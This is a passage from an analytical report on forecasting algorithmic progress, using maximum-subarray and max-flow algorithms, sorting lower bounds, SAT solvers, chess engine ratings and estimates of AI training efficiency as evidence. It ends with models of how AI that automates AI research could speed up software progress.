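An average improvement of 15% a year can come from a single discovery rather than exponential growth. One step from n² to n·log n, averaged over 75 years, gives an improvement of 6% a year for n = 1 thousand, 16% for 1 million and 26% for 1 billion. These rates are close to the medians in the table.

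Sherry and Thompson found that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps. Between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm family at O(n³) had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to O(n²). At that rate, the average wait is about 65 years.

Some families move faster. The maximum subarray problem asks which stretch of neighbouring numbers in a list has the largest sum. Sherry and Thompson give the dates and complexities, from which the speeds for a list of a million numbers follow:

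| Date | Complexity | Speed relative to the first algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1 |
| By 1979 | n² | 1 million |
| By 1979 | n·log n | 50 billion |
| 1982 | n | 1 trillion |

Every algorithm must read all n numbers. This sets a ceiling on speed, so only the constant multiplier can still improve. If a forecaster in 1979 had known this ceiling and drawn each curve through the speeds of 1977 and 1979, the exponential would have passed the ceiling within three months, and the logistic would have reached 99% of it within eight. The Arrhenius curve would have reached 28% of the ceiling in 1982 and would be at 87% in 2026. The actual speed stayed at 5% of the ceiling until 1982 and then jumped to 100%.

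Maximum flow had a much longer flat period. Quanta Magazine (2022) explains the classic method using trucks on a road network. The algorithm finds a route with spare capacity, sends as many trucks along it as will fit, updates the capacities and repeats until no route has room. It can also undo earlier choices.

*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) reviews the faster methods that followed. On sparse networks, the best bounds on running time grew roughly as m^1.5, where m is the number of links, and these bounds "stood for decades". Work published in 2021 lowered the exponent to about 1.483. The 2022 paper introduces an algorithm whose exponent approaches 1 as the network grows. For a sparse network with a million links, ignoring smaller factors, the 2021 work reduces the bound by a factor of 1.3 and the 2022 algorithm reduces it by a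 further factor of nearly 800. These gains are theoretical, and the ignored factors may matter in practice. Still, a curve fitted to the record up to 2021 would not have predicted the 2022 improvement.

### Lower bounds as ceilings

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks course notes *Outline for November 17, 2025* (2025), such proofs need special care because they must cover all algorithms, including those nobody has invented, while a single algorithm is enough to show that a speed is possible.

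*A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) derives a simple lower bound for sorting. A list of n items has n! possible orders. Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A sorting algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows like n·log n. For 1,000 items, this bound is 8,530 comparisons. Mergesort, which sorts small chunks and merges them, never needs more than 8,977, about 5% above the bound. An algorithm can reach the best possible complexity in one step, whereas logistic and Arrhenius curves approach their ceilings without ever reaching them.

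The ceiling applies only to the problem as defined. For example, counting sort doesn't compare items, so it can sort whole numbers from a limited range in O(n) steps. A family of algorithms that has reached its ceiling for speed may still improve in its use of memory. *The Space Race* (Rome, 2023) surveyed the memory use of more than 800 algorithms.

Liu looked for lower bounds for the same 113 families. In 64% of them, the best known algorithm is already optimal apart from constants, and in another 15% the possible gain is a factor that grows more slowly than n. Some of these bounds depend on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe.

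Ceilings may explain why progress slowed. According to Liu, 33% of the known families improved in the 1970s and 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson mention two other possible causes: the remaining improvements may be harder to find, and researchers may have turned to approximate algorithms.

Researchers can reach a ceiling long before anyone proves it exists. Liu describes the problem of finding the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations. Hu and Shing found an O(n·log n) algorithm in 1981, and the first proof that nothing better was possible came in 1991. For edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another, an O(n²) algorithm existed by 1968, but the matching lower bound, which rests on a conjecture, dates from 2015. During those 47 years, a forecaster couldn't have known whether progress had stopped at a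 ceiling or a better algorithm was still to be found.

No one has yet proved a limit of this kind for SAT or factoring. A fast algorithm for every SAT problem would disprove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not to find. Chapman's *A Dual Perspective on Computational Complexity* calls P ≠ NP perhaps the most famous conjectured lower bound. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* notes that nobody has proved fast factoring impossible either.

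### Progress in practice

Grace concluded in 2013 that algorithms tend to improve incrementally, along a relatively smooth curve. Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent steps, but they used a different quality measure, worst-case complexity. Grace mostly recorded how well programs performed on actual problems, where faster computers, better tuning and small tricks all help without changing the worst-case complexity.

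Progress in factoring looks especially smooth. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. AI Impacts gives approximate sizes of 20 digits in 1970, 50 in 1980 and 116 in 1990. A straight line through the 1980 and 1990 figures predicts 241 digits for 2009, close to the actual record of 232. The same line predicts 294 digits for 2017, but the record was still 232 that year. The computing used for record attempts also rose about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010, so much of the steady rise may come from better hardware and more spending.

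Grace studied SAT competitions held between 2007 and 2011 and summarized the gains as 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, solving times fell by an average of 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. Times hardly changed for about 6% of the problems, and a few problems took two to ten times longer. Older records contain jumps, such as the 15,000-fold speed-up between a 1994 and a 1996 solver, but they also include one formula that no solver listed from 1994 to 2008 could solve.

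In the "time-leap" experiment, Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers on a new computer and three new solvers on an old one. Each group solved 124 of the 200 problems, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. The researchers also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, his version of the older search method solved 4 problems. His version with clause learning, which records why a search failed so as not to repeat the mistake, solved 98. With a preprocessing step added, the two versions solved 45 and 104. Clause learning spread in the late 1990s, so a single idea produced much of the progress of that period.

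Fichte and colleagues ran solvers from several other years on the 2019 computer too, which gives a history of SAT with the hardware held constant. The forecasts below are calculated from their counts, using curves drawn through the 2003 and 2008 scores with a ceiling of 200:

| Year of solver | Best score | Logistic | Arrhenius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 76 | 7 | – |
| 2003 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 2008 | 178 | 178 | 178 |
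| 2013 | 186 | 197 | 188 |
| 2016 | 188 | 199 | 190 |
| 2019 | 195 | 200 | 192 |

An exponential through the same two points would pass 200 before 2010. The Arrhenius curve is closer to the scores after 2008 than the logistic is, perhaps because the test mixes easy problems with very hard ones. But it implies a start date of 2002, when at least four of the solvers in the experiment already existed. If the start is instead 1962, when Davis, Logemann and Loveland published the older search method, an Arrhenius curve through the 2003 score predicts 101 for 2008, far below the actual 178. The good fit therefore depends on a start date that is historically too late.

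Progress in linear programming algorithms may have slowed. Sherry and Thompson quote Martin Grötschel's estimate that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000 to this speedup, or one doubling a year. Koch and colleagues estimate a ninefold gain from 2001 to 2020, or one doubling every six years. But Grötschel's figure comes from a single model that may have been unusually favourable, so the two estimates are weak evidence of a saturating curve.

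### Averages over many families

Averaging over many families can turn jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose every family has one improvement left to find and a 33% chance of finding it in each decade. The share of families that improve is 33% in the first decade and 22%, 15%, 10% and 7% in the next four. The first and last figures match Liu's for the 1970s and the 2010s. This may be partly luck, because the example leaves out that new families kept appearing and that some improved more than once.

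In this model, the share of families improved so far closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each decade, as television ownership did each year, so the curve has no S-shape. If some families have a much smaller chance of improvement than others, the curve has a longer tail, as it does when a language model makes repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty. If the chances are spread evenly down to zero, the tail eventually matches that of an Arrhenius curve.

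Averages of speed are harder to interpret because the jumps differ so much in size. If one of 100 equally fast families becomes a million times faster and the rest don't change, the arithmetic mean of their speeds rises about 10,000-fold, the geometric mean rises by 15% and the median stays the same.

For a single family, the average gives the probability of a jump but little information about its date or size. At the pace of the 2010s, a forecast of "no improvement this decade" would be right for 93% of families. The lower bound makes the forecast more precise, because a family with a proven optimal algorithm cannot get a better complexity. If only the other 36% of families can still improve, their chance of doing so is closer to 20% per decade.

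## Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that searches possible sequences of moves and scores the positions they lead to. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played engines against one another at tournament speed and published their Elo ratings. This record is longer and denser than the records for most mathematical algorithms, but it reflects both better algorithms and faster computers, because the association changed its test hardware every few years.

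| Year | Leading engine | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz | 1,631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz | 2,138 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 450 MHz | 2,607 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1.2 GHz | 2,935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3,238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3,241 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 3,573 |
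| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero 0.29 | Graphics card | 3,586 |

The top rating on the Swedish SSDF list rose by an average of 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020. A 303-point jump in 2008 coincided with a new test computer. Hippke, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), considers the jump an artifact of the list, since similar lists don't show it. After 2020 the top rating hardly changed. On the final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), the top two engines were four points apart, with margins of error of about 30 and 50 points.

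Other testers have continued to rate engines. Pohl (2026) rates Stockfish 16, from June 2023, at 3,811 and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, at 3,905, a gain of about 30 points a year. Pohl chose the value 3,905 himself to anchor his scale, so these ratings don't extend the Swedish series. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one chess variant with shuffled starting positions and 3,829 in another, but 95 points ahead of the engine Dragon 3.3 in both.

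### Linear ratings and exponential odds

Edward Felten observed in a post for CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, that chess engines' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing capacity and algorithm performance had both grown exponentially. He suggested that designing better machines might have similarly diminishing returns. In that case, AI systems that improve AI would not cause an explosion of intelligence.

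Felten's argument treats Elo as the natural measure of output. If output is instead measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent, it also grew exponentially, doubling every 2.2 years at 54 Elo points a year, though still more slowly than the inputs. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling the compute adds 70 points, which improves the odds by only about 50%.

The rise from 1984 to 2020 implies a 72,000-fold improvement in the odds, which is hard to check by playing games. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched a recent Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match gave only a lower bound on the gap. Ratings over long periods therefore depend on chains of comparisons between engines of similar strength, and on the assumption that Elo's formula holds at every link.

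### Halving the compute

Hippke also measured how much an engine's strength depends on compute. He started with Stockfish 8, from 2016, which had a rating of 3,302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. It played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. That copy then played another with half as much again, and so on for twelve halvings. The table groups his results in threes to smooth out some of the noise:

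| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 21 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 70 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 105 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 271 |

The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The 14-point figure is uncertain, because a match of 100 games has a standard error of about 25 points if half are draws, but the overall pattern is far larger than the noise. Returns flatten at different points for different engines. Hippke cites a similar experiment with Houdini 3, in which the gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8.

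The algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measures the returns to search, not algorithmic progress. Its horizontal axis is compute, and converting that to calendar time requires a separate assumption about how quickly computers improve.

Comparing the results with those of older engines gives information about algorithms. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8, running on a personal computer from 1997, plays at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue that year. On personal computers, the engines of the day reached that level only around 2006. Hippke's first version of the experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), gave a date of 1994 instead of 1997. He revised it after replacing general processor benchmarks with measurements of Stockfish's own speed.

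### Dividing the credit

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose questions prompted Hippke's later experiments, separates three sources of progress: faster computers, software that is better on any computer, and software that is better suited to bigger computers. Comparing old and new engines on an old computer measures mainly the general improvement in software, while comparing them on a new computer also includes the gains from adapting software to bigger computers.

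Hippke ran the second kind of test with Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old engine needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Good consumer processors became about eight times faster over those years, and eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The rating gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that compares many engines and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and attributed 30–50% of the progress to hardware and 50–70% to algorithms. He tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

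This calculation probably understates the contribution of algorithms. The Stockfish team plays its versions against each other on equal hardware, so the whole 631-point gap comes from software. The 189 points from faster processors should be added to that gap, which means algorithms account for 631 of 820 points, or 77%. If the rating list also compares the engines at equal speed, algorithms account for 379 of 568 points on that list, or 67%.

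The difference between 379 and 631 points also shows how much self-play can overstate progress. Two versions of one engine evaluate positions in similar ways, so a small advantage in search may decide more games than it would against an unrelated opponent. The halving experiment used only self-play, so its total loss of 1,399 points may also be too large.

Hardware matters less in slow games. On *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Deep Rybka 4, the leader in 2011, is rated 3,193 on the four-core computer. Stockfish 9, the leader in 2018, is rated 3,437 on the same computer and 3,474 on the eight-core one. Software therefore accounts for 244 of the 281 points between Deep Rybka 4 on four cores and Stockfish 9 on eight. The halving experiment would predict this, because engines with more time per move already use so much compute that more adds little strength.

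The division also depends on the standard of play. Christiano concluded from Hippke's data that Stockfish 8's algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. This means the compute needed halved roughly every four years over the two decades between the engines. The 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is equivalent to halving every 1.6 years. The two comparisons cover different periods, but the contrast supports Christiano's point that old engines are poorly adapted to modern amounts of compute, so software progress looks greater at modern levels of play.

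### Fitting the curves

Suppose a forecaster draws an exponential and an Arrhenius curve through the leading Swedish ratings of 1984 and 2020. The Arrhenius curve also needs a start date, for which 1956, the year of an early chess program on the MANIAC computer, is a reasonable choice. Both forecasts depend on where the rating scale puts its zero. The table converts them back to the original scale:

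| Constant added to every rating | Arrhenius ceiling | Arrhenius forecast for 2040 | Exponential forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 6,000 | 4,070 | 5,220 |
| 0 | 6,600 | 4,130 | 5,520 |
| −1,000 | 8,700 | 4,340 | 6,620 |
| −1,500 | 19,300 | 4,960 | 11,110 |

A straight line forecasts a rating of about 4,650 in every row. The Arrhenius curve passes its inflection point in 1975 with the published ratings, but not until 2024 if 1,500 points are subtracted from each rating. Since even the date of the slowdown depends on where the rating scale's zero is set, a ceiling estimated this way is weak evidence about chess.

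Claims about differences between ratings don't have this problem. Two examples are that each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last, and that ratings rose roughly steadily with calendar time. They rose by 47 points a year in the 1990s, 62 in the 2000s and 35 in the 2010s. A straight line through the ratings of 1984 and 2000 predicts 3,217 for 2010, 10 points below the actual figure, though the hardware change of 2008 helped. It predicts 3,827 for 2020, which is 254 points too high. The Swedish ratings had begun to fall behind the steady pace before 2020.

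The yearly gain in chess engine ratings has two parts. Hardware contributes the points gained per doubling of compute multiplied by the number of doublings per year, and better algorithms contribute the points gained at constant compute. In Hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions, hardware contributes about 24 points a year and algorithms about 47, using the lower estimate of the rating gap. As hardware's contribution shrinks, ratings can keep rising at the same pace only if the contribution from algorithms grows or new engines make better use of extra compute. A forecaster who extends the straight-line trend in ratings assumes that one of these will happen.

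### Neural-network evaluation

For decades, programmers wrote the rules by which engines scored positions, such as the value of a bishop or the danger to an exposed king. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network for scoring positions, trained on large numbers of them. The estimated gain over Stockfish 11 was 130 Elo points (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). The Stockfish team removed the last of the handwritten scoring rules in version 16.1. By version 19, the team was training its networks on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from the rival engine Leela Chess Zero.

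Stockfish's handwritten evaluation was still improving when a neural network replaced it. Hippke puts Stockfish 11 about 150 points above Stockfish 8, or roughly 40 points a year between 2016 and 2020. The network added 130 points, about three years of progress at that pace. The switch resembles a new S-curve beginning as an old one levels off, as in the argument that a series of logistic curves can look exponential, but the evidence that the old curve was levelling off is weak. These ratings don't show how long handwritten evaluation would have kept improving.

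On the final Swedish list, Stockfish 12 is only 18 points ahead of Stockfish 11, a much smaller lead than in other testing. This difference may mean that slow games between strong engines no longer show much of the improvement.

### Draws

Chess is a finite game, so perfect play exists and strength has a ceiling, but the height of that ceiling is unknown, unlike the one for sorting. Many players believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect engine can win only when its opponent makes a serious enough mistake. Suppose two engines draw 90% of their games and the stronger one wins the rest. It scores 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. If they draw 98%, its lead is at most 7 points. Ratings can therefore bunch together near the top even if one engine evaluates positions much more accurately.

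The Swedish results fit this description. In December 2022, the top seven engines were within 18 rating points of one another. A year later, Stockfish 16 tied its matches with Leela Chess Zero and Dragon 3.3 20–20, and Stockfish 8, which was seven years older, still scored 12 of 40 points against Stockfish 16. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a larger test, in which a January 2026 version of Stockfish drew 16,705 of 27,000 games and lost only 1,358.

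Testers can recover some of the differences between engines by starting games from unbalanced positions, where one side has an advantage but not a certain win. The engines play each position twice, swapping colours, so the better engine can gain by winning with the advantage and drawing without it. In Pohl's 39,000 games from such positions, White won 14,243 and Black won 41, while 63% ended in draws. Stockfish still gains about 30 points a year when tested this way, so much of the flattening on the Swedish list may come from how the games began. But choosing positions to separate the engines also affects the size of the gaps, so we can't tell from Pohl's figures how quickly engines would improve in ordinary chess.

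The strongest engines still differ in strength. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish has won 12 consecutive seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Progress is easier to see when testers hold the quality of play constant and measure how long an engine takes to reach it. According to the Stockfish team, users who upgrade from version 14 (2021) to version 17 (2024) can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. That corresponds to speed doubling about every 15 months, while the leading rating on the Swedish list barely changed.

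## Compute needed for a fixed result

Researchers can track progress in training AI by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed result, just as chess players track how fast Stockfish reaches a given quality of analysis. Each time the compute needed halves, algorithmic efficiency doubles.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The compute needed had halved roughly every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to a threefold gain per year. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI gives an updated 95% interval for that estimate of 1.5- to 64-fold per year, so the halving time could be anywhere from two months to nearly two years.

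### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance depends on the size of the model and the amount of training. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, has the form

loss = E + u·N^(−0.34) + v·D^(−0.28).

The loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E, u and v are constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. Doubling N reduces the second term by 21%, and doubling D reduces the third by 18%. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D.

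Developers rarely train an old design at a new scale, so a direct comparison is usually impossible. Researchers can instead use a scaling law to estimate how much compute the old design would have needed to match the new one.

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to their capability estimates, which combine the results of many tests. They assumed that

C = k·ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since each generation shares a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about a sixfold gain per year.

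The result depends heavily on k. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, so that ln F rose by 1.5. Whatever compute doesn't explain must come from b:

| Value of k | Yearly rise from compute | Yearly rise from b | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
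| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22-fold |

These rough calculations are close to the published figures of 4-, 6- and 20-fold. With the statistical uncertainty for each family included, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

### Recent estimates

A simpler method skips the scaling law. For each level of capability, the researcher lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. This measures how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists. In one such estimate from 2025, included in Epoch AI's review, the compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. The average is high partly because one level,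 with few models, has a gain of about 30,000-fold a year.

Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the output of the leader's model. The method also favours models with underestimated compute, because it selects the lowest estimates.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
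| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Capability against compute | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Models with similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Catch-up estimate | Lowest compute at each capability level | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

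The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals and the last two are 80% intervals around a personal best guess (20-fold in the catch-up case). Also, the first estimate excludes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's guess includes it, although developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

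Progress looks slower when the target is easier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a halving every nine months. They give the figure in a footnote, without a source or a breakdown.

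*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay about large language models (LLMs) by a self-described non-expert, breaks down a similar figure. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware. These factors are guesses that fit the total. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

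The same essay argues that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for training it, have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year. It also argues that software tuning can't sustain exponential improvement, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit.

### Data and scale

If training became ten times more efficient every year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. DeepSeek-V3 was released almost six years after GPT-2, but Epoch AI finds such a large gain hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which don't look different enough to explain it. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came instead from better data and a few changes that help mainly at large scale.

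Developers now filter their data carefully, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A developer who has to train both models saves no compute the first time, so part of the measured efficiency gain depends on which training runs the researcher counts.

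The evidence on scale comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM, which Epoch AI reports. A power law through the two measured advantages, 6.3-fold and 26-fold, makes the advantage proportional to F^0.42. At 10²³ operations, it would reach about 14,000-fold. The study's own extrapolation, which includes other improvements, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at that scale, equivalent to 2.23-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from the Transformer and from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. The total is very uncertain because the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments.

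If the pattern holds and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, measured efficiency would rise about 1.9-fold a year without any new ideas. It would grow exponentially for as long as compute did, and would stop rising when compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Cunningham and colleagues also note that this argument may be flawed, since researchers may have concentrated on ideas that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for and find different improvements.

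Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Scale therefore can't explain all of the progress, and better data explains this improvement more easily.

### A constant rate by assumption

None of the estimates above shows that efficiency grows at a constant rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used a statistical model in which efficiency grows exponentially and depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI acknowledges in its review that laboratories' software actually differs in quality, and cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that accounting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

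The other methods also assume an exponential curve. Ho and colleagues summarise the rise in b with a straight line, and since b/k is the logarithm of efficiency, this implies that efficiency grows exponentially. The catch-up method fits straight lines to the logarithm of compute. All these methods produce a single growth rate, even if the true rate has changed.

For example, suppose efficiency had followed an Arrhenius curve with a start date of 1992 and τ = 681 years. The yearly gain would have fallen from 5.5-fold in 2012 to 2-fold in 2023. Both of those rates are within the published interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. An exponential through the endpoints would give a gain of threefold a year, the same as the published estimate. On the Arrhenius curve, efficiency in 2023 would be 9.5 orders of magnitude below its ceiling.

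A proper test would let the growth rate change over time and check whether this predicts new data better. It would need far more precise data than researchers have now.

### The research-input model

Exponential growth in efficiency could instead follow from exponential growth in research. Economists describe this with a more general version of the model of ideas introduced earlier:

(dA/dt)/A = c·L^λ·A^(−β).

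A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. As before, β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Suppose L grows exponentially at rate n. For A to grow at a constant rate g, the right-hand side must stay constant. The increase in L^λ must then exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so λn = βg and

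g = λn/β.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research staff, compute for experiments and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. This would make λ/β about 1. Progress would then be exponential only because developers keep tripling their research effort every year.

If effort stays flat instead, the equation becomes dA/dt = K·A^(1−β), where K is a constant. Separating the variables and integrating gives

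A = A₀·(1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where g is the growth rate at the moment effort stops growing. In the long run, A grows as t^(1/β). The table starts from a gain of threefold a year and uses β = 0.25, an illustrative value:

| Years since effort stopped growing | Efficiency gain with flat effort | Gain if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6-fold | 3-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 243-fold |
| 10 | 197-fold | 59,000-fold |

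This curve slows from the start but has no ceiling. Its relative growth rate eventually falls as 1/t, compared with 1/t² on an Arrhenius curve. A slowdown in efficiency gains is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling unless researchers also know how research effort changed.

### AI that improves AI

AI systems can contribute to AI research. If they do all of it, better software increases the research effort, which improves the software further. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models this feedback once AI research is fully automated.

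The model makes research input proportional to A^α, where α is the relative importance of thinking compared with running experiments. Compute for experiments stays constant. Substituting A^α for L in the research-input model makes the relative growth rate proportional to A^(λα−β). It rises with A if λα is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λα/β > 1.

Growth is faster than exponential when r is above 1, exponential when r equals 1, and slower than exponential when r is below 1. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3.4% less time than the one before. If automation initially makes software progress eight times faster, as Forethought assumes in its median case, the first doubling takes about 11 days and all later doublings would fit into 11 months. The model therefore needs a ceiling on software quality, which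 would otherwise become infinite within a year.

Forethought derives r = 1.2 by adjusting a finding from computer vision that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. It raises this figure to 4 to account for gains in capability and post-training, then lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow. It then lowers it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because the remaining improvements would be harder to find. Several of these steps are guesses. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. The roughly 60% chance of acceleration that Forethought reports is therefore a restatement of its assumptions about r.

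Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the feedback is today, when people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: how much efficiency grows with research effort, how much capability grows with efficiency, and how much research effort grows with capability. The product must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute. They set the first quantity at 1 and the second at 6.5, measuring capability in points on Epoch AI's capability index. For progress to accelerate, one extra point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

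Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's AI models made them about four times as productive, and its leading model had gained 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the effect per point is increasing.

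The comparison is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. It assumes a threefold gain each year. With Epoch AI's guess of tenfold and the same growth in research effort, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But if some of that progress came from larger training runs or purchased data, this calculation would credit researchers with too much.

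Other evidence is also mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company finds them increasingly useful. But in an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements early, then stalled once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% speed-up.

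Feedback can also end because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt". On a graph, its early phase could look like the start of unlimited acceleration.

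### The distance to the ceiling

Forethought estimates that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below its limits when AI can fully automate AI research. Part of this gap is the difference in efficiency between AI and human learning. Training a system capable of that research might take 10²⁸ operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, AI would have 2 to 6 orders of magnitude to gain before it learned as efficiently as a human.

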